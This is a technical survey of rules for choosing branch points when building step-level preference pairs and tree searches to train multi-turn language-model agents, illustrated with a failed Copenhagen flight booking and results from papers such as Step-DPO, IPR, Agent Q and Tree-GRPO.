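The failure in the Copenhagen booking is obvious by turn 6, but branching there would leave the mistake from turn 3 in the shared history, which the loss doesn't cover. Developers who resample a failed conversation therefore need a rule for picking the branch point. The rule can ignore what happened in the conversation or require a search for the error, which can take anything from one reading by a judge model to hundreds of rollouts.

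### How often each turn enters the loss

Suppose the rejected conversation has $T$ assistant turns and the loss runs from the branch point $b$ to the end. The loss then covers turn $t$ only if $b$ is no later than $t$. If $b$ is equally likely to be any turn,

$$P(\text{the loss covers turn } t) = P(b \le t) = \frac{t}{T}$$

If branch points are chosen uniformly and both branches run to the end of an eight-turn conversation, one pair in eight trains the opening turn and every pair trains the closing turn. Turns 7 and 8 account for 42% of all the turns trained, and turns 1 and 2 for 8%. With turn pairs, which cover one turn each, every turn in a $T$-turn conversation is trained by $1/T$ of the pairs. With segments of $n$ turns, turn $t$ is trained by $\min(t,n)/T$ of the pairs, so for two-turn segments only the opening turn is trained less often than the others.

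If the loss runs from the branch turn $b$ to the end of the conversation, it covers turn $t$ with probability $P(b\le t)$. This probability can't fall as $t$ rises, whatever the rule for choosing $b$, so coverage is equal only if every pair branches at turn 1. When $b$ is uniform over $T$ turns, multiplying each turn's log-ratio by $T/t$ would give every turn the same expected weight, but the telescoping sum needs equal weights within each pair.

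Branching only at errors provides no training on the turns before the first error. In the booking, training doesn't reinforce the sensible questions at turns 1 and 2, so the model's behavior at those turns may drift. It also misses conversations that succeed by luck, such as a booking in which the assistant guesses Thursday correctly, because they contain no failure to branch from.

### Every turn, or one at random

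The most thorough rule is to resample every turn. Running one alternative to the end from each of $T$ turns takes $T(T+1)/2$ new turns, which is 36 for an eight-turn conversation and 820 for a forty-turn one. Averaging over several rollouts multiplies these totals. A judge model can score every turn without rollouts, but its mistakes become errors in the labels.

Gao and colleagues branch at a random turn, which requires no search. In the eight-turn hotel conversation, only the cancellation at turn 6 is faulty, so a random branch starts there one time in eight. A quarter of the branches start at turn 7 or 8, when the reservation is already gone, so both continuations fail and DPO cannot use the pair because neither is better. If the branch starts before turn 6, the model decides again whether to cancel in each continuation, and the outcome depends mostly on that decision. Training on a turn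 pair then rewards or penalizes an earlier, harmless turn for the outcome. Gao and colleagues' squared loss can average out such errors over many pairs, and it also allows training on ties.

### The first error a judge can name

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, branched at the first wrong step in a solution. They had a model solve mathematics problems in numbered steps and kept the solutions with wrong answers. GPT-4 or a person then checked the steps in order until one was wrong. The model wrote several new continuations from the correct steps before the error. The first step of a continuation that reached the right answer became the chosen side of the pair, and the wrong step became the rejected side. Some chosen steps needed another check because a flawed step can still lead to a right answer.

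This rule takes little work because the judge only has to locate the error, not correct it. Training on 5,000 pairs raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 64.1% on MATH, compared with 62.5% for plain DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.0 point, compared with 0.2 for plain DPO. *Full-Step-DPO* objects that the method depends heavily on people or GPT-4 to find the error.

That dependence is a bigger problem in conversations than in proofs, where a step either follows or doesn't. Flying on Friday to a Saturday wedding looks reasonable until the user mentions Thursday's dinner, so a judge who reads forward and stops at the first obvious error may accept turn 3. A judge who starts at the refusal and works backwards reaches turn 6, which presented the wrong order, and then turn 4, which recommended a Friday flight. To get to turn 3, the judge has to ask where Friday came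 from and notice that the user never said it.

### How often judges find the right turn

Most measurements come from a benchmark of failed runs by teams of language-model agents, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). People marked the decisive error in each run, and a judge had to name the exact step. Judges that read the whole log at once did worse on the shorter runs than random guessing, which scored 19.1%. Judges that went through the log step by step did better. *FALAT* (2026) later searched along the dependencies between steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a plain prompt.

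| Judge | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, 2025 | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step, 2025 | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT, best configuration | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |

The short runs average 9 steps and the long ones 29. Judges have improved a great deal since 2025, but even the best miss the exact step in about half of the short runs and most of the long ones. Small differences between the newest models mean little, because the percentages that Zheng and colleagues report are consistent with a test set of only 28 long runs, where one run changes the score by 3.6 points. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) also describes human labels of this kind as often ambiguous.

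There is little comparable data for conversations. The researchers who checked where GPT-4o located errors for SDPO mostly agreed with it, but they were reviewing its answers, which is easier than finding the erroneous turn themselves.

When FALAT misses the right step, its prediction is usually close, and *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports accuracy with a tolerance of a few steps. For choosing a branch point, a prediction that is too early is better than one that is too late. In the booking example, the wrong search happens at turn 3. A branch at turn 2 still includes that search in the loss if the loss continues past turn 2, though it also trains on one harmless turn. A branch at turn 4 puts the wrong search into the shared history, where the loss can't include it however long the segment is.

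A model's internal activations may contain more information about the error than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of small models reading the logs. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the exact step in 47.6% of the short runs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. However, the classifiers need labeled failures to train on, and Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *ReCast* that unprocessed activations separate the original error from other steps only to a limited extent.

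### Along an expert's conversation

Another rule is to branch from an expert's successful run where the model would do worse. *Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called IPR that does this. For each turn $t$, the model receives the expert's first $t-1$ turns and the replies to them, then continues to the end. A frozen copy of the model finishes the task five times from the model's turn $t$ and five times from the expert's, and each turn's score is its average outcome. If the model's turn scores lower than the expert's by more than a threshold and the model's run also ends worse, the two continuations form a pair. The loss covers both continuations to the end.

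IPR trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model to an average reward of 71.3 out of 100 on WebShop, compared with 67.4 for ETO, but training took about three times as long. The rollout scores ranked up to 82% of pairs the same way as a hand-written scoring rule.

IPR branches only from histories that an expert produced. After its own mistakes, the model ends up in histories the expert never visits, and the branched pairs don't teach it what to do there. In the booking example, the expert asks for the day at once, so the model has no reason to guess it in branches that start at turn 2 or later. Only the branch from turn 1 can expose the guess, and at that turn the model asked a sensible question about luggage.

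IPR combines branched pairs with whole-conversation pairs and a supervised loss on the expert runs. Removing the branched pairs lowered the score on a database-query task from 61.3 to 58.0, and removing the supervised loss instead lowered it to 31.7. The supervised loss trains the model on every expert turn, including those where it made no error, and also keeps the chosen side of each pair from becoming less likely. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

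### Where the chance of success jumps

Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes pivotal token search, which chooses branch points by measuring where the model's chance of success changes. The search takes a response to a question with a checkable answer and estimates the chance of success at various points by having the model finish the response many times from each. If the chance changes by more than a set amount across a stretch of text, the search splits the stretch in two and examines both halves. It stops splitting when the change is too small or when it reaches a single token, which is pivotal if it changes the chance by more than the set amount. Each preference pair shares the text up to a pivotal token, and its two sides are single tokens, one that raises the chance of success and one that lowers it.

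The same splitting search, applied to turns, can locate a single sharp drop in a 64-turn conversation with estimates at 8 points instead of 65. But it can miss a drop followed by an equal recovery within one stretch, because the estimates at the two ends of the stretch are then the same.

Pivotal tokens often aren't errors, and they can be probable tokens. In one example, two ways of clearing fractions from an equation are equally valid, but the model succeeds more often after one of them. The search also works on successful responses, so it can find a harmful token in a response that succeeded by luck. In a solution that GPT-4o got right, one token with a probability of 0.12 made failure much more likely. Ordinary DPO with this solution as the chosen response would have strongly reinforced that token.

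A first round of DPO on about 250,000 pairs, nearly all from this search, raised Phi-4's MATH score from 77.1 to 80.5. Conventional full-response pairs alone raised it to 77.6. On ArenaHard, a chat benchmark scored by GPT-4, the conventional pairs did better, and using both kinds did best.

The main obstacle is the number of rollouts required. With ten rollouts at each of two points and a true success rate of 50% at both, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of 0.22, so a threshold of 0.2 would flag many turns by chance. A hundred rollouts at each point reduce the standard error to 0.07. The report used 529 completions per token for its illustration with GPT-4o.

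In a conversation, the chance of success also depends on random variation in the user's replies. When it jumps from one history to the next, the cause may be the assistant's turn or a lucky reply from the user, such as the helpful answer about luggage. Separating the two requires sampling new user replies to the same assistant turn, which is possible with a simulated user but not with a recorded person.

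### Where the model is uncertain

Another signal, which takes much less compute, is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, $H = -\sum_j p_j\log p_j$. It is 0.69 if the model is split evenly between two tokens and 0.20 if the split is 95% to 5%. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (Dong, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after a tool reply, and more after search results than after the output of a Python program.

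Their method, ARPO, reserves part of its sampling budget for branches. After each tool reply, it compares the entropy of the next few tokens with the entropy at the start of the run. With $\Delta H_t$ for the normalized increase, it computes

$$P_t = \alpha + \kappa\,\Delta H_t$$

and starts extra continuations if $P_t$ exceeds a threshold, where $\alpha$ and $\kappa$ are constants. The measurement costs almost nothing, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. ARPO outperformed methods that sample only complete runs while making half as many tool calls in training. It is a reinforcement learning method, not a form of DPO, but a developer could build preference pairs from the same branches.

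Entropy can be high even when the only uncertainty is about wording, such as whether to write "Which day" or "What day". *APPO* (2026) therefore combines entropy with a measure of how much a token affects the likelihood of what follows. Several uncertain turns in a row can also use up the branching budget in one part of the conversation, so *Agentic Entropy-Balanced Policy Optimization* (2025) penalizes consecutive branches.

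Branching after a tool reply is also too late if the tool call was wrong. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) therefore branches before the call, and only if all the sampled runs that used a tool have failed. Any rule based on entropy can still miss a confident mistake. For example, an assistant that always assumes people fly the day before a wedding shows no uncertainty at turn 3, so the rule would not branch there.

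### Replacing a turn and running the rest

You can also change a turn to test whether it caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) has a language model propose three small corrections to each step of a failed run except the last. It then recomputes the steps that follow and marks the corrected step as responsible if any of the three corrections turns failure into success. The smallest successful edit and the original step form a pair. CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 43%, at an API cost of roughly 5 to 15 cents per repair. The researchers propose the pairs for preference training but haven't yet trained on them.

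The test shows that changing this step can rescue the run, which is weaker than showing that the step was wrong. In an additional experiment on 100 failed runs from GSM8K, with five proposed replacements per step, 615 steps had at least two that succeeded, or about six steps per run. The model writing the corrections is also given the right answer, although its instructions forbid using it directly. The repaired runs were executed only for the programming benchmark, while for the others a language model predicted or graded the result.

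Chance can also make a harmless turn look like the cause of a failure. Suppose the model succeeds 30% of the time from a given history, regardless of which reasonable turn it takes next. If three replacement turns get one rollout each, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1-0.7^3$, or about 66%. Rerunning the original turn the same number of times and comparing average success rates would show that the replacements are no better.

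*Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses both replacement and a judge, and does train on the result. For every step of a failed run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes five alternatives and scores them along with the original. If the original scores below 0.45 and an alternative above 0.65, the model in training continues from the alternative. The alternative is used in a turn pair only if the model then reaches a correct answer. The researchers compared this method with other rules on an 8-billion-parameter agent, using 103 web research questions from GAIA and 100 from XBench-DeepSearch.

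| Pairs | GAIA | XBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 35.9 | 23.0 |
| Whole expert run against whole failure (ETO) | 38.9 | 22.0 |
| Every step, scored by the judge | 38.9 | 25.0 |
| Expert path (IPR) | 44.6 | 24.0 |
| Verified replacements | 49.5 | 29.0 |

The lead over IPR is about five questions on each benchmark. It comes partly from the choice of branch point and partly from having Claude write the chosen turns. When the agent wrote both the chosen and rejected turns at the same branch points, the GAIA score was 42.7.

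Verification clearly helped. Without it, the judge's selections produced 4,126 pairs and a GAIA score of 43.6. With it, only 671 pairs remained, so about five in six of the judge's preferred replacements had not led the agent to a correct answer. Skipping the judge and verifying alternatives at every step produced 1,967 pairs and a score of 48.5, nearly the same as the full method. The judge therefore mainly saved computation. The researchers estimate that the full method used 19% more tokens than scoring every step.

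### The rules applied to the booking

| Rule | Branch point in the failed booking |
|---|---|
| Every turn | Turns 1 to 6 |
| Random turn | Turn 3 in one pair out of six; a loss that runs to the end covers turn 3 in half of the pairs |
| First error named by a judge | Turn 3 if the judge traces where Friday came from; otherwise probably turn 4 or 6 |
| Expert path | Turn 1, where the expert asks for the day |
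| Jump in success | Turn 3, if the model rarely corrects the date later |
| Uncertainty after a tool reply | Turn 4, where the model chooses among three Friday flights |
| Replacement | Potentially any turn, since asking for the day at any point before the refusal could save the booking |

Replacement has another problem here. For an editor who knows the right answer and prefers small edits, the obvious repair at turn 3 is to change "11 June" to "10 June" in the flight search. The booking then succeeds, but the resulting pair trains the assistant to guess Thursday. Asking for the day is the correction that would help other travellers, but it is a larger edit.

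A more careful search would trace the wrong date back through the turns that used it, then test the turns where the error might have started. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes one such method, ErrorProbe, which works backwards from a visible symptom and checks candidate steps by running tools or the environment.

### Errors that can and cannot be undone

Even a correctly located error can make a poor branch point if the model often recovers from it. Let $p$ be the chance of success after the better turn and $q$ the chance after the faulty one. With one fresh rollout on each side, the outcomes differ with probability $p(1-q)+q(1-p)$. Among the pairs where they differ, the better turn wins a share of

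$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 0.8. If nothing can repair the error, $q$ is 0, so 80% of the pairs have a winner and all of their labels are correct. If the model recovers 60% of the time, $q$ is 0.6, so only 44% of the pairs have a winner and 27% of their labels are wrong.

Keeping the recorded failure as the rejected side avoids these reversed labels but overstates how bad the error was. The run failed partly because the model happened not to recover, but labeling the pair this way attributes the whole failure to the original mistake. If labels follow the difference in value, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0, the better turn should win 69% of comparisons when the model can't recover from the error and 55% when it recovers 60% of the time.

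The turn containing an irreparable error is also the last turn where a branch can still succeed. In the hotel conversation, every continuation after the cancellation fails, so a later branch gives DPO no preferred response. But the better turn must have a real chance of success. If $p$ is also close to zero, either the conversation had already failed at an earlier turn or the task is too hard for the model. The Phi-4 developers therefore searched only questions that the model answered correctly between 20% and 80% of the time.

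Whether an error can be repaired depends on the model that continues the conversation. The wrong search at turn 3 of the booking does no harm if the assistant then asks whether Friday suits the traveller. Turn 3 is a good branch point for a model that never asks, but turn 4 is better for one that usually does, because the failure came from skipping the question. Both responses in a pair branched at turn 4 follow the wrong search, and the pair teaches the assistant to confirm the travel day before it recommends a flight.

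## Tree search over agent steps

A developer who can't tell which turn caused a failure can branch at many turns of the same task and compare the outcomes. Resampling every turn equally often takes a lot of compute. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method from game-playing programs, instead runs most of its rollouts on the branches that have gone well so far. It produces a tree of histories with an estimated value for each turn, and any two turns that follow the same history can form a preference pair.

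### How the search spends its rollouts

Each node of the tree is a history, and the branches leaving it are candidate assistant turns. The search starts at the user's request and repeats four steps: selection, expansion, rollout and back-propagation.

Selection walks down the existing tree. At each history $h$, it follows the candidate with the highest upper confidence bound, here in the form that Putta and colleagues use in *Agent Q*:

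$$a^* = \arg\max_{a_i}\left[\bar Q(h,a_i) + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{1+N(h,a_i)}}\,\right]$$

$\bar Q(h,a_i)$ is the average outcome of the rollouts that have passed through turn $a_i$, $N(h,a_i)$ is the number of those rollouts, and $N(h)$ is the total over all candidates at history $h$. The square-root term is a bonus for candidates with few rollouts, and the constant $c$ sets its size. A candidate gets another rollout either because its average outcome is high or because it has had few rollouts.

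When selection reaches a history without candidates, the search expands it. A Go program can list every legal move, but an assistant can write anything, so the search samples $K$ candidate turns from the model. The model then finishes the task from one of them, which is the rollout. Back-propagation carries the outcome $u$ back up the path and updates every turn on it:

$$\bar Q(h,a) \leftarrow \frac{N(h,a)\,\bar Q(h,a) + u}{N(h,a)+1}, \qquad N(h,a) \leftarrow N(h,a)+1$$

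Researchers first made preference pairs this way for mathematics. In *Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared sibling steps of a solution by their search values and preferred the step with the higher value. To save computation, they rolled out only one step ahead and counted a solution still unfinished at that point as 0.

### One node of the booking tree

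Suppose the search has made 20 rollouts through turn 3 of the Copenhagen booking, with $K=4$ and $c=1$.

| Candidate for turn 3 | Visits | Successes | Average | Bonus | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the day | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 1.32 |
| Search Thursday on a guess | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 1.52 |
| Search Friday on a guess | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Search the whole week | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

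The next rollout goes to the Thursday guess, which has a good record and few visits.

If a pair needs a gap of more than 0.3 in average success, four of the six possible pairs qualify. Two of them compare the Friday guess with better turns: asking beats it by 0.60 and the Thursday guess beats it by 0.55. These gaps are about 2.7 and 2.0 standard errors, so they are probably real. The other two pairs compare asking and the Thursday guess with the whole-week search. Their gaps are the largest, but the evidence for them is the weakest because the whole-week search has had only one rollout. A turn that succeeds 60% of the time fails its first rollout 40% of the time, so the developer should drop both pairs or run more rollouts of the whole-week search.

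A value threshold alone can't detect this problem. If five equally good candidates each succeed half the time and get one rollout each, the node has a 94% chance of yielding a pair with the largest possible gap in estimated value.

The pair that prefers the Thursday guess to the Friday guess has a different fault, which more rollouts won't fix. Every rollout in this tree involves the same traveller, who has a dinner on Thursday that the assistant doesn't know about. A tree grown from a single task therefore measures how well a guess suits that task's hidden facts. The value of a turn should be an average over all the travellers who might have written this history, and many people with a Saturday wedding would fly on Friday.

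### Agent Q

Putta and colleagues applied this kind of search to web agents in 2024. Their agent writes a thought, a browser command and an explanation at every turn, plus a plan at the first. Only the command affects the website, but the loss covers the whole turn because the agent's later decisions also depend on the other parts. Two candidates can therefore contain the same command with different reasoning, and any difference between their first results is then due to chance.

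Websites give no reward until the task ends, so the search has little to go on at first. Putta and colleagues fill the gap by asking the base model to rank the $K$ candidates. It picks the most useful one, they remove that candidate from the list, and the model picks again until all have a place. The ranking guides early exploration and also enters the value from which they make pairs:

$$Q_{\text{mix}}(h,a_i) = \alpha\,\bar Q(h,a_i) + (1-\alpha)\,S(h,a_i)$$

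where $S$ is a score based on the ranking and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Two explored siblings become a turn pair if their mixed values differ by more than a threshold.

The ranking can correct the lucky guess in the booking. Suppose the model ranks asking first, the whole week second, Friday third and Thursday last, with scores of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. With $\alpha=0.5$, the mixed values are 0.90 for asking, 0.38 for Thursday, 0.33 for the whole week and 0.27 for Friday. At a threshold of 0.3, three pairs remain, and asking is the preferred turn in all of them. The ranking helps here because it is based on what the assistant knew at each turn. The same model proposes the turns, though, so if it always defaults to flying the day before, it might well rank Friday first. Putta and colleagues kept the ranking critic frozen and suggest that training it would help.

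They also train without a separate reference model. When the agent samples a turn, they store its probability, which the DPO loss later uses as the denominator of the log-ratio. For a model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, this saves 140 gigabytes of memory. The partition function still cancels, as their Theorem 1 requires, because sibling turns come from the same model and follow the same history. But if the store also holds turns from earlier training rounds, the penalty pulls different pairs towards different versions of the model.

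### What the search added on two websites

The main test was OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site. Putta and colleagues generated requests from restaurant names, dates, times and user details. They used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to evaluate each run from the final screenshot and the list of actions. A run counted as a success if the agent set the right date, time and party size, entered the user's information correctly and completed the reservation.

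| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, untrained | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 62.6% |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned on 600 successful runs | 67.2% |
| The same, then DPO on whole runs labeled by outcome | 71.8% |
| The same, then DPO on tree pairs labeled by outcomes alone | 75.2% |
| The same, then DPO on tree pairs labeled by mixed values (Agent Q) | 81.7% |
| Llama 3 fine-tuned on successes, with search at test time | 84.3% |
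| Agent Q, with search at test time | 95.4% |

The paper's headline result is a rise from 18.6% to 81.7% after a day of data collection. Ordinary fine-tuning on successful runs accounted for 49 of those 63 points. With labels based only on outcomes, replacing whole-run pairs with tree pairs added 3.4 points, and adding the model's ranking contributed another 6.5. About two-thirds of Agent Q's lead over outcome-only DPO therefore came from the ranking rather than the rollouts.

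Search at test time raised the fine-tuned model's score by 17 points, more than preference training did. But comparing search with a single attempt isn't fair, because the searching agent tries several courses of action on the site before it settles on one. Training on the tree gives part of the same benefit to an agent that has only one attempt at the booking.

In the earlier experiments on WebShop, by contrast, tree pairs added only 0.9 points over outcome-only DPO. Putta and colleagues started from xLAM-v0.1-r, a model already fine-tuned for agent tasks, and tested it on 1,087 shopping requests. It found the right product 28.6% of the time, and fine-tuning on successful runs raised this to 31.3%. Outcome-only DPO reached 37.5% according to a figure caption and 40.6% according to the text. The higher number matches the 9.3-point gain over fine-tuning that the text also reports.

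Search at test time raised the untrained model to 48.4% and the model trained on tree pairs to 50.5%, just above the human average of 50.0%. After DPO, the agent tended to pick the best match from the first page of results and almost never opened the next page, but search forces it to try alternatives.

### Why longer tasks gain more

Putta and colleagues attribute the difference to task length. A WebShop task takes 6.8 steps on average and an OpenTable booking takes 13.9. If one turn decides the outcome, a preference pair of whole runs spreads the label over about seven turns for WebShop and fourteen for OpenTable. With the shorter runs, the model can learn which turns matter from outcomes alone. Under Pernot and Retault's square-root rule, crediting each turn separately could improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of at most 2.6 for WebShop and 3.7 for OpenTable.

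The two experiments also used different models and different kinds of website, so they can't establish that length was the cause. Ji, Ma and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning*, because they varied the task while keeping the model the same. They trained five models to answer questions with a search engine. Some questions need one lookup, which gives a tree about two steps deep, and others need facts from several documents, which takes three or four steps. Tree-based training beat training on independent runs by 0.6 to 4.1 points on the single-lookup questions and 1.4 to 10.1 points on the multi-document ones. The gain was larger on the multi-document questions for four of the five models.

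### Which siblings to pair

Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Decision-Making for LLM Agents via Step-Level Q-Value Models*, use a simpler rule than a threshold. They pair each turn of the most successful run in the finished tree with its lowest-value sibling. In the booking node, that sibling is the search of the whole week, whose only rollout failed. The lowest of several noisy estimates is often low by chance, especially when it is based on few visits.

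Their search also stops as soon as a run earns full reward, which can leave the siblings barely explored. They trained a small model with DPO to score candidate turns, and it ranked 83% of held-out pairs correctly on WebShop but only 67% on HotPotQA, a question-answering task. They attribute the lower accuracy on HotPotQA to early stopping and the task's all-or-nothing reward.

Even so, pairs of single turns were more useful than pairs of whole runs. A small agent that chose the best of five candidates by this model's scores earned an average reward of 0.61 on WebShop. It earned 0.50 with a scoring model trained on whole-run pairs and 0.30 with no scoring model. The experiment trained only the scoring model, so it shows that turn pairs are better for learning to recognize good turns, but not necessarily for learning to write them.

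*FastMCTS* (Li, Lv et al., 2025) uses visit counts to decide how much of each branch a preference pair covers. The method is applied to mathematics problems and keeps every step of a rollout in the tree for later use. If several rollouts have passed through a step and all failed, it treats the step as bad and pairs it with a sibling that has led to a correct answer. If the siblings have had only one rollout each, with different outcomes, it pairs the complete continuations instead.

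This makes sense given the loss. In mathematics, no random replies intervene, so the outcome is a suitable label for a complete continuation. But a turn pair needs the value of the turn, and one rollout is a poor estimate of it. The number of failed rollouts needed to reject a step depends on the difficulty of the task. A step that leads to success 30% of the time still has a 34% chance of failing three rollouts in a row, and a 3% chance of failing ten.

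The rule is also strict because Li and colleagues treat every step on the way to a right answer as correct. In the booking example, the Friday guess succeeded in one of five rollouts, so it wouldn't count as bad, even though asking does far better. Conversations often recover from mistakes, so comparing averages loses less information for them.

With the same number of generated tokens, the search found over 30% more correct solutions than independent sampling. After a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was fine-tuned on those solutions, DPO with both kinds of pair raised its average over eight benchmarks from 55.6 to 56.6. When the training data came from 50,000 Chinese school problems instead, DPO left the score on university entrance questions unchanged at 62.3.

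Some developers run the search but discard most of the tree. In *DEPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use MCTS to collect whole runs and label each one good or bad by its reward and number of steps. *Improving Multimodal Reasoning via Worst Dimension Optimization* (2026) describes DPO on pairs of whole search trajectories whose scores differ by a set margin. Both approaches get varied runs from the search, but they bring back the problem of faultless turns on the losing side.

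### Building a tree from finished runs

A tree can also be built without a live search. In *TGPO*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) run an agent several times on the same web task and merge the runs wherever they reach the same state. Two states count as the same if their URLs match after standardization and either their screenshots are identical or the agent has taken the same effective actions since the URL last changed. Different actions taken from a merged state become siblings in the tree.

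Merging exposes contradictions in outcome labels. The same click in the same state can belong to both a run that later succeeded and one that later failed, so labeling every step by the final outcome marks it both right and wrong. Chen and colleagues found such conflicts in 39% of the labels for Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on real websites, and in 27% for a set of Chinese shopping tasks. When they trained with KTO, a relative of DPO that uses single examples marked good or bad, taking labels from the merged tree instead of the raw runs raised the success rate from 27.1% to 34.4% on the first set and from 72.9% to 77.6% on the second.

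TGPO scores an action by adding rewards for effectiveness, valid format and progress towards the goal, then subtracting a penalty for looping, rather than by using average success. The progress term is the length of the shortest possible route divided by that of the route through the current state. This suits a web task with complete instructions, but it would penalize a useful question in conversation. In the booking example, guessing Thursday leads to a ticket in six turns and asking for the day takes seven, so asking would score 0.86 on progress and guessing would score 1.

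The loss is ordinary DPO on sibling actions, with each pair multiplied by

$$w = \frac{|r_w - r_l|}{\sigma_h}$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the chosen and rejected actions and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the rewards of all actions at that state. Chen and colleagues intend this to focus training on the most important decisions. The formula can't do that across states, because multiplying every reward at a state by ten leaves the weight unchanged. If a state has only two actions, the standard deviation is half the gap between them and the weight is always 2, however much or little is at stake. The weight only distinguishes between pairs at the same state when there are three or more actions. Applied to the success rates in the booking node, it would be 1.7 for asking against the Friday guess and 2.3 for asking against the whole-week search, which has the least reliable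 estimate.

The method still did better than unweighted DPO, which also used labels from the tree. It reached 38.4% on Online-Mind2Web, against 34.0% for DPO, and 78.6% on the shopping tasks, against 72.1%. The shopping set has only 50 tasks, so the method's one-point lead there over KTO with tree labels amounts to half a task.

### Tree-GRPO and the link to DPO

MCTS is slow because each rollout depends on the results of the earlier ones, whereas language models generate text most efficiently in large parallel batches. Ji and colleagues therefore choose branch points at random. Their method, Tree-GRPO, first generates $M$ complete runs of a task, each of which starts a tree. It then picks $N$ random turns in each tree, continues from all of them at once, and can repeat this $L$ times. The result is $M(LN+1)$ runs. If a complete run costs $B$, a branch from a random turn costs about half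 as much, so the expected total is

$$MB + \tfrac{1}{2}MLNB$$

if each of the $M$ trees receives its $N$ branches in every round. (The printed formula leaves out $M$ in the second term.) With $M=2$, $N=2$ and $L=1$, six runs cost as much as four independent ones.

Tree-GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that trains on advantages. A run's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. The method adds two advantages for each run, one relative to its own tree and one relative to all the runs for the task. The advantages within a tree sum to zero, so they have almost no net effect on turns shared by all its branches, apart from differences in branch length, much as shared turns cancel in a DPO pair.

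Ji and colleagues show that the gradient of the within-tree part has the same form as that of step-level DPO. Their proof assumes that only two continuations are possible from a given history, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Let $p$ be the probability of the winning one. The average reward is $p$, so the winner's advantage is $1-p$ and the loser's is $-p$. Weighting each by how often it occurs gives

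$$p(1-p)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p - \nabla_\theta\log(1-p)\big]$$

For DPO with $\beta=1$ and no reference model, the gradient has the same bracket with a weight of $1-p$ in front.

This result is more limited than it seems because it assumes only two continuations, whose probabilities add up to one. The only possible improvement is then to raise $p$, which any sensible method will do. The bracket equals $\nabla_\theta p$ divided by $p(1-p)$, so the within-tree gradient is the gradient of the success probability, and the DPO gradient is the gradient of its logarithm. A real assistant has many more possible continuations, so DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a pair and move it to a third, which the assumption rules out.

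The difference in weights also matters when the model rarely succeeds. At a 5% success rate, DPO's weight is 0.95, while the within-tree weight is only 0.05 because random sampling rarely finds the winning branch. At a 95% success rate, both are 0.05. In practice, Tree-GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the proof omits. This would make the within-tree weight $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, or 0.22 at both success rates.

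On the questions that need several documents, Tree-GRPO raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score from 31.8 to 36.8 with sampling equivalent to about four runs per question. Independent runs reached only 33.9 with four times as much sampling. The larger number of runs explains part of the gain, since sampling with the tree but comparing all runs in a single group gave 33.8. Adding the within-tree comparison contributed the other three points. With the within-tree comparison alone, training collapsed when each tree had three branches but worked with seven, scoring 34.6.

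Branching in the middle of a turn was much worse. When Ji and colleagues let branches start at any token the model wrote, the average fell to 22.2, below that of independent runs. Phi-4's single-token pairs worked well in 2024, but they came from a search for tokens that changed the chance of success. Tree-GRPO picks its branch points at random, and most tokens within a search query don't affect the outcome.

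Two reinforcement learning papers from 2026 continue in this direction. *TSR* proposes searching over trajectories to produce rollouts for multi-turn training. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* describes constructing preferences with eight sibling rollouts per task, on WebShop and ALFWorld's household tasks.

### Going back to an earlier state

A tree search has to return to the same history many times, and each time the environment must be restored to the matching state. This is easy in mathematics, where the history is just text, and in a simulated shop that the developer can reset. On a live booking site, a rollout that runs to the end may make an unwanted reservation, and the table may then be unavailable for the next rollout. Putta and colleagues warn that mistakes with emails, payments or official filings can be hard to reverse, and suggest additional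 safety checks and human supervision.

If the environment changes between two rollouts, the siblings no longer start from the same state, even if the agent's record of the conversation is identical. For example, a candidate that the search tries later may lose because someone else has booked the last table at a restaurant. Merging finished runs removes the need to return to an earlier state, but it doesn't solve this problem, since two pages that look identical can have different stock levels or account details behind them.

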